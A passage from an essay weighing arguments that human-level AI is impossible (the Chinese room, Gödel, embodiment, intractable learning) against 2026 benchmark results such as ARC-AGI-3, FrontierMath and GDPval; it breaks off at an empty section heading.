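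Rapaport explains the difference between simulation and emulation in terms of functions. Suppose a person's behaviour amounts to computing a function *f*, which turns each input into an output. A machine simulates the behaviour if it also computes *f*, no matter how. It emulates the behaviour if it computes *f* in the same way, perhaps with the same algorithm and data structures. For example, two people sort a shuffled pack of cards, one by repeatedly picking out the lowest card left and the other by inserting each card into its place in a growing row. They get the same result, so each simulates the other, but neither emulates the other.

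Many AI researchers, and in Rapaport's view probably most, want only to simulate human intelligence. They would be content with a machine whose ability fell within the human range, and they have no interest in copying a particular person's brain. Rapaport borrows the physicist Frank Wilczek's analogy of a hot-air balloon pilot, who would find a description of every atom of the gas inside the balloon useless and distracting.

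Landgrebe and Smith, as quoted by Rapaport, define emulation as the imitation of one entity's behaviour by another, without mentioning what goes on inside. On that definition, their premise that an AGI must emulate the human brain and nervous system is fairly modest, since it requires only that the machine behave as people do. But their other premise, that emulation requires a predictive model, becomes doubtful. A jazz pianist, for example, can improvise convincingly in the style of Thelonious Monk without being able to predict what Monk would have played on a given night.

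The stricter definition of emulation is copying the brain's inner workings. This definition makes it more plausible that emulation requires a predictive model, but less plausible that an AGI has to emulate the brain. Landgrebe and Smith's argument works only if both premises are true under the same definition.

In the symposium, they deny that they ever asked for a perfect emulation. They say nobody has any idea how to emulate even a parrot's intelligence, at any level of exactness. Rapaport had asked what turbulence has to do with cognition, and they reply that blood flows turbulently through the brain and that the brain's electrical activity also has some features of turbulence. This may be a good answer to the charge of perfectionism, but it doesn't counter the suggestion that a machine with no blood vessels could get similar results by other means.

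### Coping with storms and markets

Landgrebe and Smith also have an argument that does not depend on copying the brain. A human-level AI would have to cope with the complex systems people live among, such as the weather, the economy and other people. If nobody can model these systems adequately, no program can cope with them. Simon calls this the argument from coping and traces it mainly to a paper they wrote in 2021. If the argument is sound, it rules out a human-level program of any design.

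Simon replies that "cope" can be understood in two ways. In a demanding sense, people cope with a hurricane only if they do as well as someone who had an adequate model of it. They can't do that, so they board up their windows, leave when forecasters tell them to, and sometimes die. In a looser sense people do cope, but then rough models are enough, and the best tools people have are imperfect computer models. So either people do not cope with hurricanes, or coping does not require the kind of model that Landgrebe and Smith call impossible. The same is true of a stock market crash.

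Rapaport makes a similar point about driving. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need reliability that only a mathematical proof can provide, but human drivers have never had it. He would count a self-driving car as good enough if it had fewer serious accidents in total than human drivers, even if some were of a kind that humans avoid.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that they never made the argument in the form Simon gives it, and they agree that his version is flawed. They believe that people evolved to cope with constantly changing surroundings by using a universal intelligence that no logic system can have. Even if this correctly explains how people cope, it does not rule out a program doing equally well in some other way.

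### Predicting a hurricane and producing one

Simon also uses hurricanes to distinguish two meanings of modelling. Suppose a hurricane forms in the Atlantic on Monday, and forecasters want to know where and when it will reach land. They measure the wind, air pressure and sea temperature, but their instruments are spaced apart and every reading has a small error. Because the hurricane is chaotic, these errors grow. By Friday the forecast may have the wrong town and hour, and the forecasters cannot predict landfall to the minute and the square mile. Philosophers would say that they have failed to model a token, meaning this particular hurricane.

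Now suppose other scientists want to study hurricanes in general. They run similar equations on an invented patch of warm ocean, and a storm forms. Its winds rotate around a calm eye, and it draws energy from the water and weakens when it crosses land. It matches no storm in history, which is fine because the scientists wanted a model of hurricanes as a type. The small errors that ruined the forecast do no harm here, because a slightly different starting point produces a different hurricane.

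Someone who hopes to live on as a computer program faces the same problem as the forecasters. They need a copy of one particular brain, and chaos may prevent the copy from behaving as the original would have. (Simon thinks survival may still be possible, since people change over time and remain the same people.) Someone who wants to build an AGI needs only a new system with human-level intelligence, which, as Simon stresses, need not be as complex as a human being. Somebody might build such a system even if nobody can predict what a given brain will do.

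The analogy is imperfect because meteorologists can write down the physics of a storm, while neuroscientists have no comparable equations for thinking. Simon accepts that nobody has yet shown this type of emulation to be possible. A simulated hurricane also does no real damage, but Rapaport argues that an emulation can be the real thing when what it reproduces consists of information, and he thinks this applies to cognition. A program that imitates someone doing a sum gets the answer, and a program that imitates a chess player can beat a real opponent.

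### Building what nobody can model

Saba's second objection is that people can build systems that they cannot model. His example is a LISP program that changes its own behaviour as it runs. Because of the halting problem, no general method can predict what all such programs will do, yet they run on ordinary computers. Landgrebe and Smith chose the halting problem as their example of mathematical impossibility, but here it supports Saba's objection.

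Landgrebe and Smith could answer that the programmer still has a complete mathematical description of the program, namely its code. But engineers who train a neural network also have its complete code and parameters, and they cannot predict from these everything the network will do. If engineering requires only a complete description, engineers could have one of an AGI without anybody having a predictive model of the brain.

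Simon goes further and suggests that digital systems can themselves have the seven features. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The rules fit into a few lines, but in general people have to run the game to see what a pattern will do. Neural networks are another example. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. This process often gets stuck in one region of the possible settings, which makes it non-ergodic, and it can be chaotic or nearly so. Simon adds that even after training, a language model takes account of context when it processes a text.

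Landgrebe and Smith reply that a logic system can produce outputs like those of a complex system without becoming one. They give the chatbot ChatGPT as an example, and accept that its output somewhat resembles that of a human intelligence. In their earlier essay on Harris, they explained the success of machine translation in the same way, writing that its inventors built a logic system that approximates some of the outputs of human language closely enough to be useful.

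For the question of what machines can do, this concession matters more than whether the machine counts as complex. If approximations are good enough for translation, Landgrebe and Smith need a further reason to think approximations will never be good enough for the other things people do with language.

### The predictions about language and crows

The clearest predictions Landgrebe and Smith drew from their theory are about conversation. Rapaport quotes their claim that it is impossible "to even begin to collect" the data for training a neural network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. They argued that conversations vary too much for any sample to be representative. The philosopher Ernie Lepore, endorsing the first edition, wrote that AI systems apply patterns from earlier dialogues to new ones, and that "the old patterns never work".

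OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the book came out. In 2023 Rapaport wrote that ChatGPT arguably did generate appropriate responses to any given conversation, although it did not understand them. Later language models are better at conversation and at many tests of reasoning and programming. They still make mistakes, but anyone can type a pun or a cry for help into a chatbot and see that it usually responds appropriately, contrary to what Landgrebe and Smith expected.

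In the symposium, they defend the prediction by counting possible conversations. After a few exchanges, they say, a conversation could have taken more courses than there are stars in the galaxy, so nobody could collect enough training material. The arithmetic is right. If every remark had 1,000 plausible replies, four replies in a row would allow 1,000⁴, or a trillion, different conversations. But a program can handle cases it has not been given before. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, and a short program can add any pair.

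The comparison with addition shows that the number of possibilities alone does not make a task impossible. It does not prove that machines can master conversation, because addition follows a simple rule and conversation does not. To be impossible for machines, conversation would also have to be too irregular for a program to generalise from examples, and the fluency of language models is evidence against that.

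Landgrebe and Smith say that ChatGPT has changed nothing. They describe it as narrow AI, a very long equation with billions of parameters that computes the most likely sequence of symbols and can respond only to prompts about what was in its training material. In their view, it only reacts to its users and never takes part in a conversation, because it knows nothing about the world and does not understand what it produces. The second edition of their book, published after ChatGPT's release, adds a chapter on the status of physics but keeps the chapter title "Why machines will not master human language".

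This defence shifts the prediction from capability, meaning whether a network responds appropriately, to human intelligence, meaning whether it understands its own responses. People can check the first by reading transcripts, but no transcript could prove Landgrebe and Smith wrong about the second. They may well be right that language models understand nothing. If so, a machine without understanding can do much of what they thought required a mastery of language, which was their test for AGI.

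Their answer does contain testable claims. They say that language models cannot deal with anything truly new, and that nobody can engineer a machine to look after young children in a playground or silence a heckler with a witty reply. Their theory gains or loses support as engineers try to build machines that do these things.

The prediction that nobody will build a machine to match a crow's intelligence is harder to judge. In their essay on Harris, Landgrebe and Smith extend it to rabbits. Following the philosopher Max Scheler, they define intelligence as the ability to act suddenly and appropriately in a new situation, without training or trial and error. A crow does this when it finds food in an unfamiliar place or escapes from unexpected trouble. Language models have no bodies to feed or protect, but they can draft a contract or explain a proof, which no crow can. If the prediction is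 about surviving in the wild, language models are hardly evidence against it. If it is about solving unfamiliar problems of any kind, including verbal ones, it already looks doubtful.

### A limit on copying the brain

Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody will ever have an adequate model of the brain, that would only rule out building a human-level machine by copying the brain. Engineers might still build one that works differently, just as aircraft designers succeeded after they gave up on flapping wings. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin made this point in 1977, in a remark that Rapaport quotes: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

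Landgrebe and Smith can extend the limit to other designs in two ways. They can argue that emulating the brain is the only route to AGI, but rejecting the known alternatives one by one cannot rule out designs that nobody has thought of yet. Or they can use the argument from coping, which applies to every design but sets a standard that people do not meet either. A machine without an adequate model of the weather or the market could still outperform people at forecasting storms or trading shares if its approximations were better than theirs.

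## What would the arguments about understanding, logic and learning rule out?

Other defenders of the impossibility premise do not rely on the theory of complex systems. Some argue that a computer could never understand or feel anything. Others argue that it could never match a mathematician's insight, cope with everyday life, or learn to behave like a person. Each argument is relevant to whether machines could outperform or control people only if it implies a limit on what machines can do, not just on what they are.

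### The Chinese room

Searle published the best known of these arguments in 1980, in a paper called "Minds, Brains, and Programs". He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. Searle knows no Chinese, but he matches the shapes against the rulebook and passes back the shapes it prescribes. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. His reasoning has three steps:

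1. A computer running a program does what Searle does in the room, which is to manipulate symbols according to their shapes.
2. Searle does not come to understand Chinese by doing this, however good his answers are.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the system, as a processor is only one part of a computer, and that the understanding belongs to the whole, including the rulebook and the characters. A Chinese speaker's individual brain cells don't understand Chinese either. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

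Defenders of the systems reply think that Searle would then have two separate sets of thoughts in one head, and that his sincere report in English would cover only one of them. They also distrust intuitions about such an unrealistic case. A language model with a billion parameters needs roughly two billion arithmetic steps for each word or part of a word, which would take a person more than 60 years at one step a second. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

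Searle's argument does not settle the question of control, because it assumes from the start that the program's answers are perfect and so cannot show that they will be poor. He accepts that a program could duplicate a Chinese speaker's outward behaviour, which Landgrebe and Smith say no program will ever do. He also regarded the brain as a biological machine that can think, and allowed that people might build another machine with the same causal powers. His conclusion that a program alone cannot supply understanding is therefore narrower than the premise that machines will never have human intelligence.

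Bishop applies the Chinese room to neural networks, such as one that learned to pick out cats after Google trained it on 10 million unlabeled images from YouTube videos. As further evidence that such networks do not understand images, he cites an experiment in which researchers made networks misclassify pictures by changing them too slightly for people to notice. The same changes could fool a second network trained on different pictures. These mistakes limit performance, but the Chinese room gives no reason to expect them, since Searle makes no mistakes in it. If a lack of understanding makes machines unreliable, we can find out how unreliable only by testing them.

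### Dancing with pixies

Bishop's own argument, "Dancing with Pixies", is that running a program cannot make a computer conscious. Given a fixed series of inputs, a robot's program might pass through states A, B, C and D. A cup of tea also passes through a series of physical states as it cools. Anyone can pair the tea's first state with A, its second with B, and so on, and under this pairing the tea has gone through the same computation as the robot. If the computation were enough to make the robot conscious, the tea would be conscious too, and so would every other object. Bishop finds it absurd that little conscious "pixies" should be everywhere, so he concludes that no computation is enough for consciousness.

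Chalmers, one of several critics Bishop lists, objects that running a program takes more than passing through a list of states. The robot would have done something else if its inputs had been different, whereas the tea would have cooled the same way. Bishop has replied that what the robot feels now cannot depend on parts of the program it never uses, because engineers could delete them without changing anything that happens during the run.

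Neither side's position limits what the robot can do. A chess program wins games whether or not it feels anything. Pairing the tea's states with the program's states does not let the tea play chess, because somebody has to run the program first to know which states to pair.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Unlike Searle and Bishop's arguments, an argument from mathematical logic sets a limit on what machines can achieve. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas published it in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose made it widely known with his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*.

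The argument is about formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and a computer can follow such rules mechanically. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved the sentence, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove it, which is exactly what the sentence states, so the sentence is true. Lucas and Penrose argue from this as follows:

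1. Suppose that everything a mathematician can prove is what some formal system F can prove.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
3. The mathematician can see that this sentence is true.
4. So the mathematician can establish something that F cannot, and the supposition is false, whichever system F is.

The usual reply is that step 3 claims too much. The mathematician can see only that *if* F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and F can prove this conditional statement too. To drop the "if", the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to be the mathematician's own reasoning, and nobody knows that their own reasoning is free of contradictions. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he thought were evident, until Bertrand Russell showed him in 1902 that they led to a contradiction. The philosopher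 Paul Benacerraf added that people might be machines without being able to find out which program they run, in which case they could not write down their own Gödel sentence.

Penrose answers that individual mistakes do not matter, because mathematicians can correct them and end up with methods they have good reason to trust. But having good reason to trust a method does not prove that it will never produce a contradiction. People also seem to have blind spots much like F's. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley suggested the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but this does not show that they have better minds than he does.

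Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts doubts about language models by the kind of limit they imply. He classifies the Gödel argument, in its direct form, as a claim that some of what people do is uncomputable, meaning that no ordinary computer could do it, however long it ran. If true, this would place a strict limit on the performance of every future program.

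The limit Gödel proved is also very narrow. A program that reasons within a formal system can add that system's Gödel sentence as an axiom and prove it in one line, although the enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence. The theorem applies only to systems that never contradict themselves. A program that guesses, as people do, can state truths it cannot prove. A machine could prove more useful theorems than every living mathematician without proving its own Gödel sentence, and proving that sentence would not obviously help it run a company or win a war.

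Penrose believes that human understanding in general relies on the same uncomputable insight. If so, machines might also fall short at invention or strategy, but this wider claim doesn't follow from Gödel's theorem. Bishop, who cites Penrose with approval, still expects computers to keep getting better at playing chess, driving cars and predicting the weather. Ruling out computers also doesn't rule out every machine. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose allows that human thought may be some kind of computational process, but not one that an ordinary computer can carry out. Engineers who understood such a process might build a device that used it.

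### A body and a life among people

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI research in the 1960s, argued that computers could not acquire intelligence because they have no body, childhood or culture. *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (Fjelland, 2020) defends this view against later developments in AI.

Dreyfus's main argument was about tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. A cyclist, for example, stays upright by steering along a series of small curves. For a given lean, the curvature has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and knowing it would not help anyone ride. If programmers can give a computer only what somebody can state, the computer will lack most of what people know.

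Neural networks weakened this argument because they learn from examples. Expert Go players often judge a position by intuition and can say only that it has "good shape", yet AlphaGo learned to make better judgments than theirs. Fjelland accepts that computers can handle this kind of tacit knowledge, but thinks they can do so only in an idealised world, such as a board game, that is fundamentally different from the world people live in.

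Fjelland also argues that human-like intelligence needs causal knowledge. A correlation does not show which of two things causes the other, so somebody has to intervene and see what changes. During a cholera epidemic in London in the 1850s, the physician John Snow found 315 deaths per 10,000 households supplied by one water company and 37 per 10,000 supplied by another. Snow had a suspected pump sealed, and the epidemic ended. Fjelland argues that computers cannot learn about causes in this way because they are not in the world and cannot act on it.

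Google's attempt to track influenza through internet searches shows what can go wrong without causal knowledge. At first the system tracked the disease faster than doctors' reports could. In 2013 it predicted twice as many visits to doctors as health authorities recorded, probably because it relied partly on searches that were common in winter but unrelated to flu.

Fjelland does claim a limit on performance. He concludes that computers cannot pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in a typed conversation. His evidence includes his own chats with Mitsuku, a program that had won an annual Turing test competition five times. He asked Mitsuku whose hand he would be holding if he shook its hand. It answered correctly but called the question dumb, and then could not explain why. He writes that any child could have explained it. Current language models can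 too, so this evidence no longer supports his conclusion, though a defender of Dreyfus could look for subtler failures.

The causal argument does not depend on Mitsuku, but it has other problems. Intervening in the world requires a way to act and a way to observe the result, and a computer can have both without a childhood. A program that shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and counts their purchases is running an experiment. After training on 150,000 human games, AlphaGo improved by trying out moves against earlier versions of itself. People also don't always need to intervene to learn about causes. Fjelland himself describes how researchers investigated smoking and lung cancer by comparing existing groups of people, because they could not wait decades for an experiment's results.

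He draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who argues that learning programs work with associations and cannot reason about interventions. Guerzhoy treats Pearl's argument as a claim about what language models can learn from data. Pearl gives no reason to think that a neural network that learned about causes would be unable to represent them.

A robot with a body and a long upbringing among people might also meet Dreyfus's conditions. Fjelland limits his conclusion to computers that have had no upbringing, share no culture and do not act in the world. Bishop, who also thinks minds depend on bodies, replies that installing a program in a "conventional tin can robot" would not be enough. This makes the requirement harder to meet, but it also makes it less clear which tasks a machine would fail at without meeting it.

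Understanding other people is the ability that these arguments could most plausibly rule out for machines. Fjelland borrows an example from the writer Theodore Roszak, in which a skilled psychiatrist has an office in the Buchenwald concentration camp. His patients have nightmares and believe that people are watching them and mean to hurt them, and they all get worse despite his efforts. Nobody could make sense of these patients from their brain chemistry, and a machine that knew only their symptoms would presumably fail too. But so would a human doctor who did not know where the office was, and a single sentence could tell either of them. Fjelland accepts that people understand the prisoners to some degree, even though few can imagine being one.

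If Fjelland is right, machines will do badly at tasks that depend on having lived a human life, which would hinder any machine that had to win people over. This weakness would matter less in settings that already consist mostly of data, such as a stock exchange or a computer network. Fjelland also offers little reassurance about how people will use AI, warning that those who overestimate it will often replace something that works well with something inferior.

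### Learning to behave like a person

The most technical argument comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any systems built in the near future will be at best "decoys" that distort people's view of their own minds.

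A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with the problem's size that large cases can't be solved in practice. Suppose one method takes *n*² steps for a problem of size *n*, and another takes 2ⁿ. At *n* = 100, the first needs 10,000 steps. The second needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second around 40,000 years. At *n* = 120, the second method would take the same computer about 40 billion years.

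The theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she has time for. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. She has to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that responds to situations as people do. The standard is very low, since her program only has to beat random choice by a small margin:

Pr[A(*s*) ∈ B*ₛ*] ≥ |B*ₛ*| / |B| + ε(*n*)

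Here *s* is a situation, A(*s*) is the program's response, B*ₛ* is the set of responses that would be human-like in that situation, and B is the set of all possible responses. The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as *n*, the length of the situation's description, grows, but no faster than 1/*nᵈ* for some fixed *d*. If 10 of 1,000 responses are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*², Ingenia's program would need to succeed only 1.01% of the time. She doesn't have to find such a program reliably, but her chance of finding one must not be negligible.

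Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is too hard, because an efficient way to do it would also solve a problem that theorists know to be intractable. That problem starts with strings of zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to find out which. If Ingenia had an efficient method of learning, she could apply it to these strings and check whether the resulting program beat a coin. That would solve the problem efficiently, so no such method can exist, given standard assumptions in the field.

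Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, disputes this proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). His main objection is that Ingenia's examples can come from any source that a computer could efficiently sample in the proof, while in the informal description they come from human behaviour. Human behaviour is much more orderly than many such sources. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for example, and photographs have a structure that random dots lack. A method might learn from human behaviour but fail on the strings of zeros and ones, in which case it would not solve the intractable problem.

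To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet researchers trained a neural network to do it in 2012. It would even imply the same about learning to sort bright pictures from dark ones. He argues that van Rooij and colleagues have shown only that every learning method fails on some source of data, which computer scientists already knew, and have not shown that human behaviour is such a source.

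An older theorem has the same limitation. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 result by Blum and Rivest that, for a network with only two hidden units and one output unit, deciding whether any weights would classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete. Nobody knows an efficient method for every case of such a problem, and most experts think none exists. But the theorem is about the worst case, and engineers successfully train far larger networks on the data they have.

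Defenders of the theorem could reply that human behaviour is almost as varied as the proof requires, because people can carry out any algorithm by following instructions. Guerzhoy doubts this because people have limited working memory and usually need pen and paper for a long calculation. If the examples include the written steps, learning becomes easier. Removing the steps could make the task impossible to learn, but also artificial. For instance, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person had encrypted with a secret random key, but this has little to do with human intelligence.

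Practical methods can succeed because they suit some kinds of data better than others. Engineers designed the network that learned ImageNet to suit images, and other designs may suit language or planning. A report in Neerlandistiek (2024) of a talk by van Rooij describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers build such assumptions into their designs.

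None of this proves that machines can learn to be human-like. Guerzhoy acknowledges this, and says that people may never find a design suited to the task. His critique appeared in 2026 in the journal that published the theorem. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, he argues more generally that physical processes on Earth produced beings who use language. If no physical process could do this efficiently, either the standard assumptions of complexity theory are wrong or something extraordinarily unlikely happened. This is a good reason to doubt that every way of producing human-level ability is intractable. But evolution did not work by learning from records of human behaviour, so the argument has little bearing on Ingenia's method.

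If the theorem held for real human behaviour, Ingenia's program would fail to act as people do, whatever went on inside it. But acting as people do is different from getting better results than they get. AlphaGo became stronger by playing against itself and sometimes chose moves that human experts would not have considered. A system that van Rooij and colleagues would call a decoy could likewise outperform people at a task without resembling them.

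The table sets out what would follow if each argument were sound.

| Argument | What machines would lack | Would it limit outperforming? | Would it limit control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese room (Searle) | Understanding that comes from running a program | No | No |
| Dancing with pixies (Bishop) | Consciousness that comes from running a program | No | No |
| Gödel's theorem (Lucas, Penrose) | Insight into some mathematical truths, and perhaps insight more generally | Only at tasks that need this insight | Only if gaining control needs it |
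| Embodiment (Dreyfus, Fjelland) | Practical and causal knowledge of the human world, unless they have a body and a life among people | Yes, at tasks that need this knowledge | Partly: it would hinder control that depends on understanding people |
| Intractable learning (van Rooij and colleagues) | Human-like behaviour learned from data in a feasible time | Only at tasks that require behaving as people do | Only if gaining control requires behaving as people do |

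## Can a machine that lacks human intelligence outperform people?

A machine could get better results than people even if no machine ever understands, feels or wants anything. Landgrebe and Smith accept that some game-playing programs already do, and add that these programs do not know the rules of the games they play. On their account, AlphaGo won without knowing the rules of Go or the strategies that human observers saw in its moves.

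This concession refutes, for at least some tasks, the premise that outperforming people requires understanding. A program without any understanding has beaten the best Go players in the world. Landgrebe and Smith can accept this because their claim is about the whole range of problems that people deal with. They and their critics disagree about how far beyond board games a machine without understanding can outperform people.

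### What counts as confined

Landgrebe and Smith limit their concession to confined, "completely rule-determined" settings with a low-dimensional phase space, meaning that a fairly short list of quantities describes every situation that can arise. In Go, the list is little more than the contents of the board's 361 points. Engineers also had to prepare the problem for AlphaGo by supplying examples of legal play, which the software could not have found on its own.

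Landgrebe and Smith draw a contrast with *One Boy's Day*, a 1951 book in which the psychologist Roger Barker and his colleagues followed Raymond, a seven-year-old in a small Kansas town, through a single day. Their record of his surroundings takes up some 450 pages. Everything Raymond did depended on where he was, and a machine that emulated him would have to handle the same constantly changing variety of settings.

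Most paid work lies somewhere between a Go board and Raymond's day. Recent tests of AI cover part of that range.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games with no instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The non-profit that runs the test tried the games on about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. People were able to solve every game, though not necessarily every participant solved them all.

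ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026. The scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses, which are programs that pass the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

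With the second harness and its maximum effort setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. On average it used about half as many. ARC Prize calculated each median only from players who completed the level, so players who gave up do not make people look worse. Before the test came out, ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than machines, even once machines could finish the games.

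Much of the criticism has been about the gap between the two scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports researchers' warnings that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation rather than general intelligence.

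These are good reasons not to use the 99.9% score to compare one company's model with another's. For a comparison with people, the Provider Adapter may be the fairer test, because people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* makes the same comparison to human memory. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes, and Astra falls well short of that. People are also still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000 in computing, while ARC Prize paid its participants roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

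Astra's notes from the games are relevant to whether it understood them. It recorded objects, positions and rules in its own shorthand, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of changes to two moving parts. Astra worked out the rules for itself, wrote them down and used them to plan its moves, whereas Landgrebe and Smith said that AlphaGo won without knowing any rules. They could reply, as they do with the dollar bill, that the notes mean something only to the people who read them. If they are right, Astra played unfamiliar games more efficiently than a typical person without understanding them.

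ARC-AGI-3 is still a confined setting, because the same action in the same situation always has the same effect and each game has a fixed goal. ARC Prize writes that the games do not represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The result removes only one of the conditions Landgrebe and Smith attached to their concession, that engineers must supply examples of the particular game. Even that is in some doubt, because developers can train their models on the games ARC Prize has published, which are similar in kind to those it withholds for scoring.

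### Research mathematics

Mathematics also has fixed rules, but the number of things a mathematician might try next is enormous. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a test of 43 exceptionally hard problems from research mathematics. Epoch AI estimates that a typical problem in the wider FrontierMath collection takes a specialist several hours and that the hardest take days. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the Tier 4 problems, usually by doing a few weeks of new research and condensing it into a question whose answer a computer can check.

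When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026). The figure comes from OpenAI, which rounds it to 98% in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. It matches 40 correct answers out of 41, and Epoch AI keeps 41 of the 43 problems private. Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning it is too easy to show differences between the best models.

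The comparison with people is indirect here because Epoch AI reports how long experts need, not how a group of them scored. The problems come from fields as far apart as number theory and topology, so probably no single mathematician could solve nearly all of them in a few days each. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which is a reason to want outside confirmation.

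A computer checks only the final answer, so a model can get full marks for a lucky shortcut. When the test came out, models had solved just three Tier 4 problems, using assumptions that were correct but inadequately justified. Jay Pantone, the Marquette University mathematician who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. This is evidence against the idea that Astra gets its results only by avoiding the mathematics, though one mathematician's reading of one solution can't settle whether the model understands mathematics.

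A second test prevents shortcuts by requiring a complete proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, picked them as significant and difficult. A model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

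Epoch AI gave each of five models one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a budget of $300 per attempt. Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved five of the problems at least once, while more than 170 attempts at the other problems all failed. The computing for all the attempts cost over $220,000. The Lean requirement adds a lot of work. An earlier 18-page proof of another Erdős problem grew to 1.2 million lines in Lean.

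Astra scored 3% on these problems and people scored zero, because Bloom chose only problems that nobody had solved. That makes the comparison unfair to people, since it leaves out every Erdős problem that mathematicians had already solved. It also means that Astra could not have copied the solutions from anyone. Astra failed at most of the list, but it did better at settling these particular problems than every mathematician who had tried them.

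### Practical work

Skill at mathematics does not carry over evenly to other work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra leads Epoch AI's index of overall capability with a score of 166. In software engineering, it scores 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scores 167.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias, Proehl and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models against experienced professionals in 44 occupations. The professionals supplied realistic tasks from their jobs, along with their own finished work. Other experts in each occupation then compared this work with a model's version, without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, did as well as the professional or better in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.2 did so in about 71%.

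OpenAI ran the study and reported the later figure itself. The 71% includes ties as well as wins. The tasks came with clear instructions and all the necessary files, and a model had to deliver the work only once. An accountant or a nurse also has to find out what the task is, notice when it changes and answer for the result months later. The study therefore shows that a machine can match or beat professionals at many well-defined pieces of their work, but not that it can do their jobs.

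Astra's scores on practical work are harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. Business Standard reports 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. Astra often fails these tests, but without scores for people on the same tasks, it is unclear whether people would fail less often.

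Models can also fail in ways that an employer would find hard to accept in a person, however knowledgeable. One is giving a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measures how often models do this on factual questions they can't answer correctly. It reports that this "hallucination rate" was 51% for Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

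### Good predictions without the law behind them

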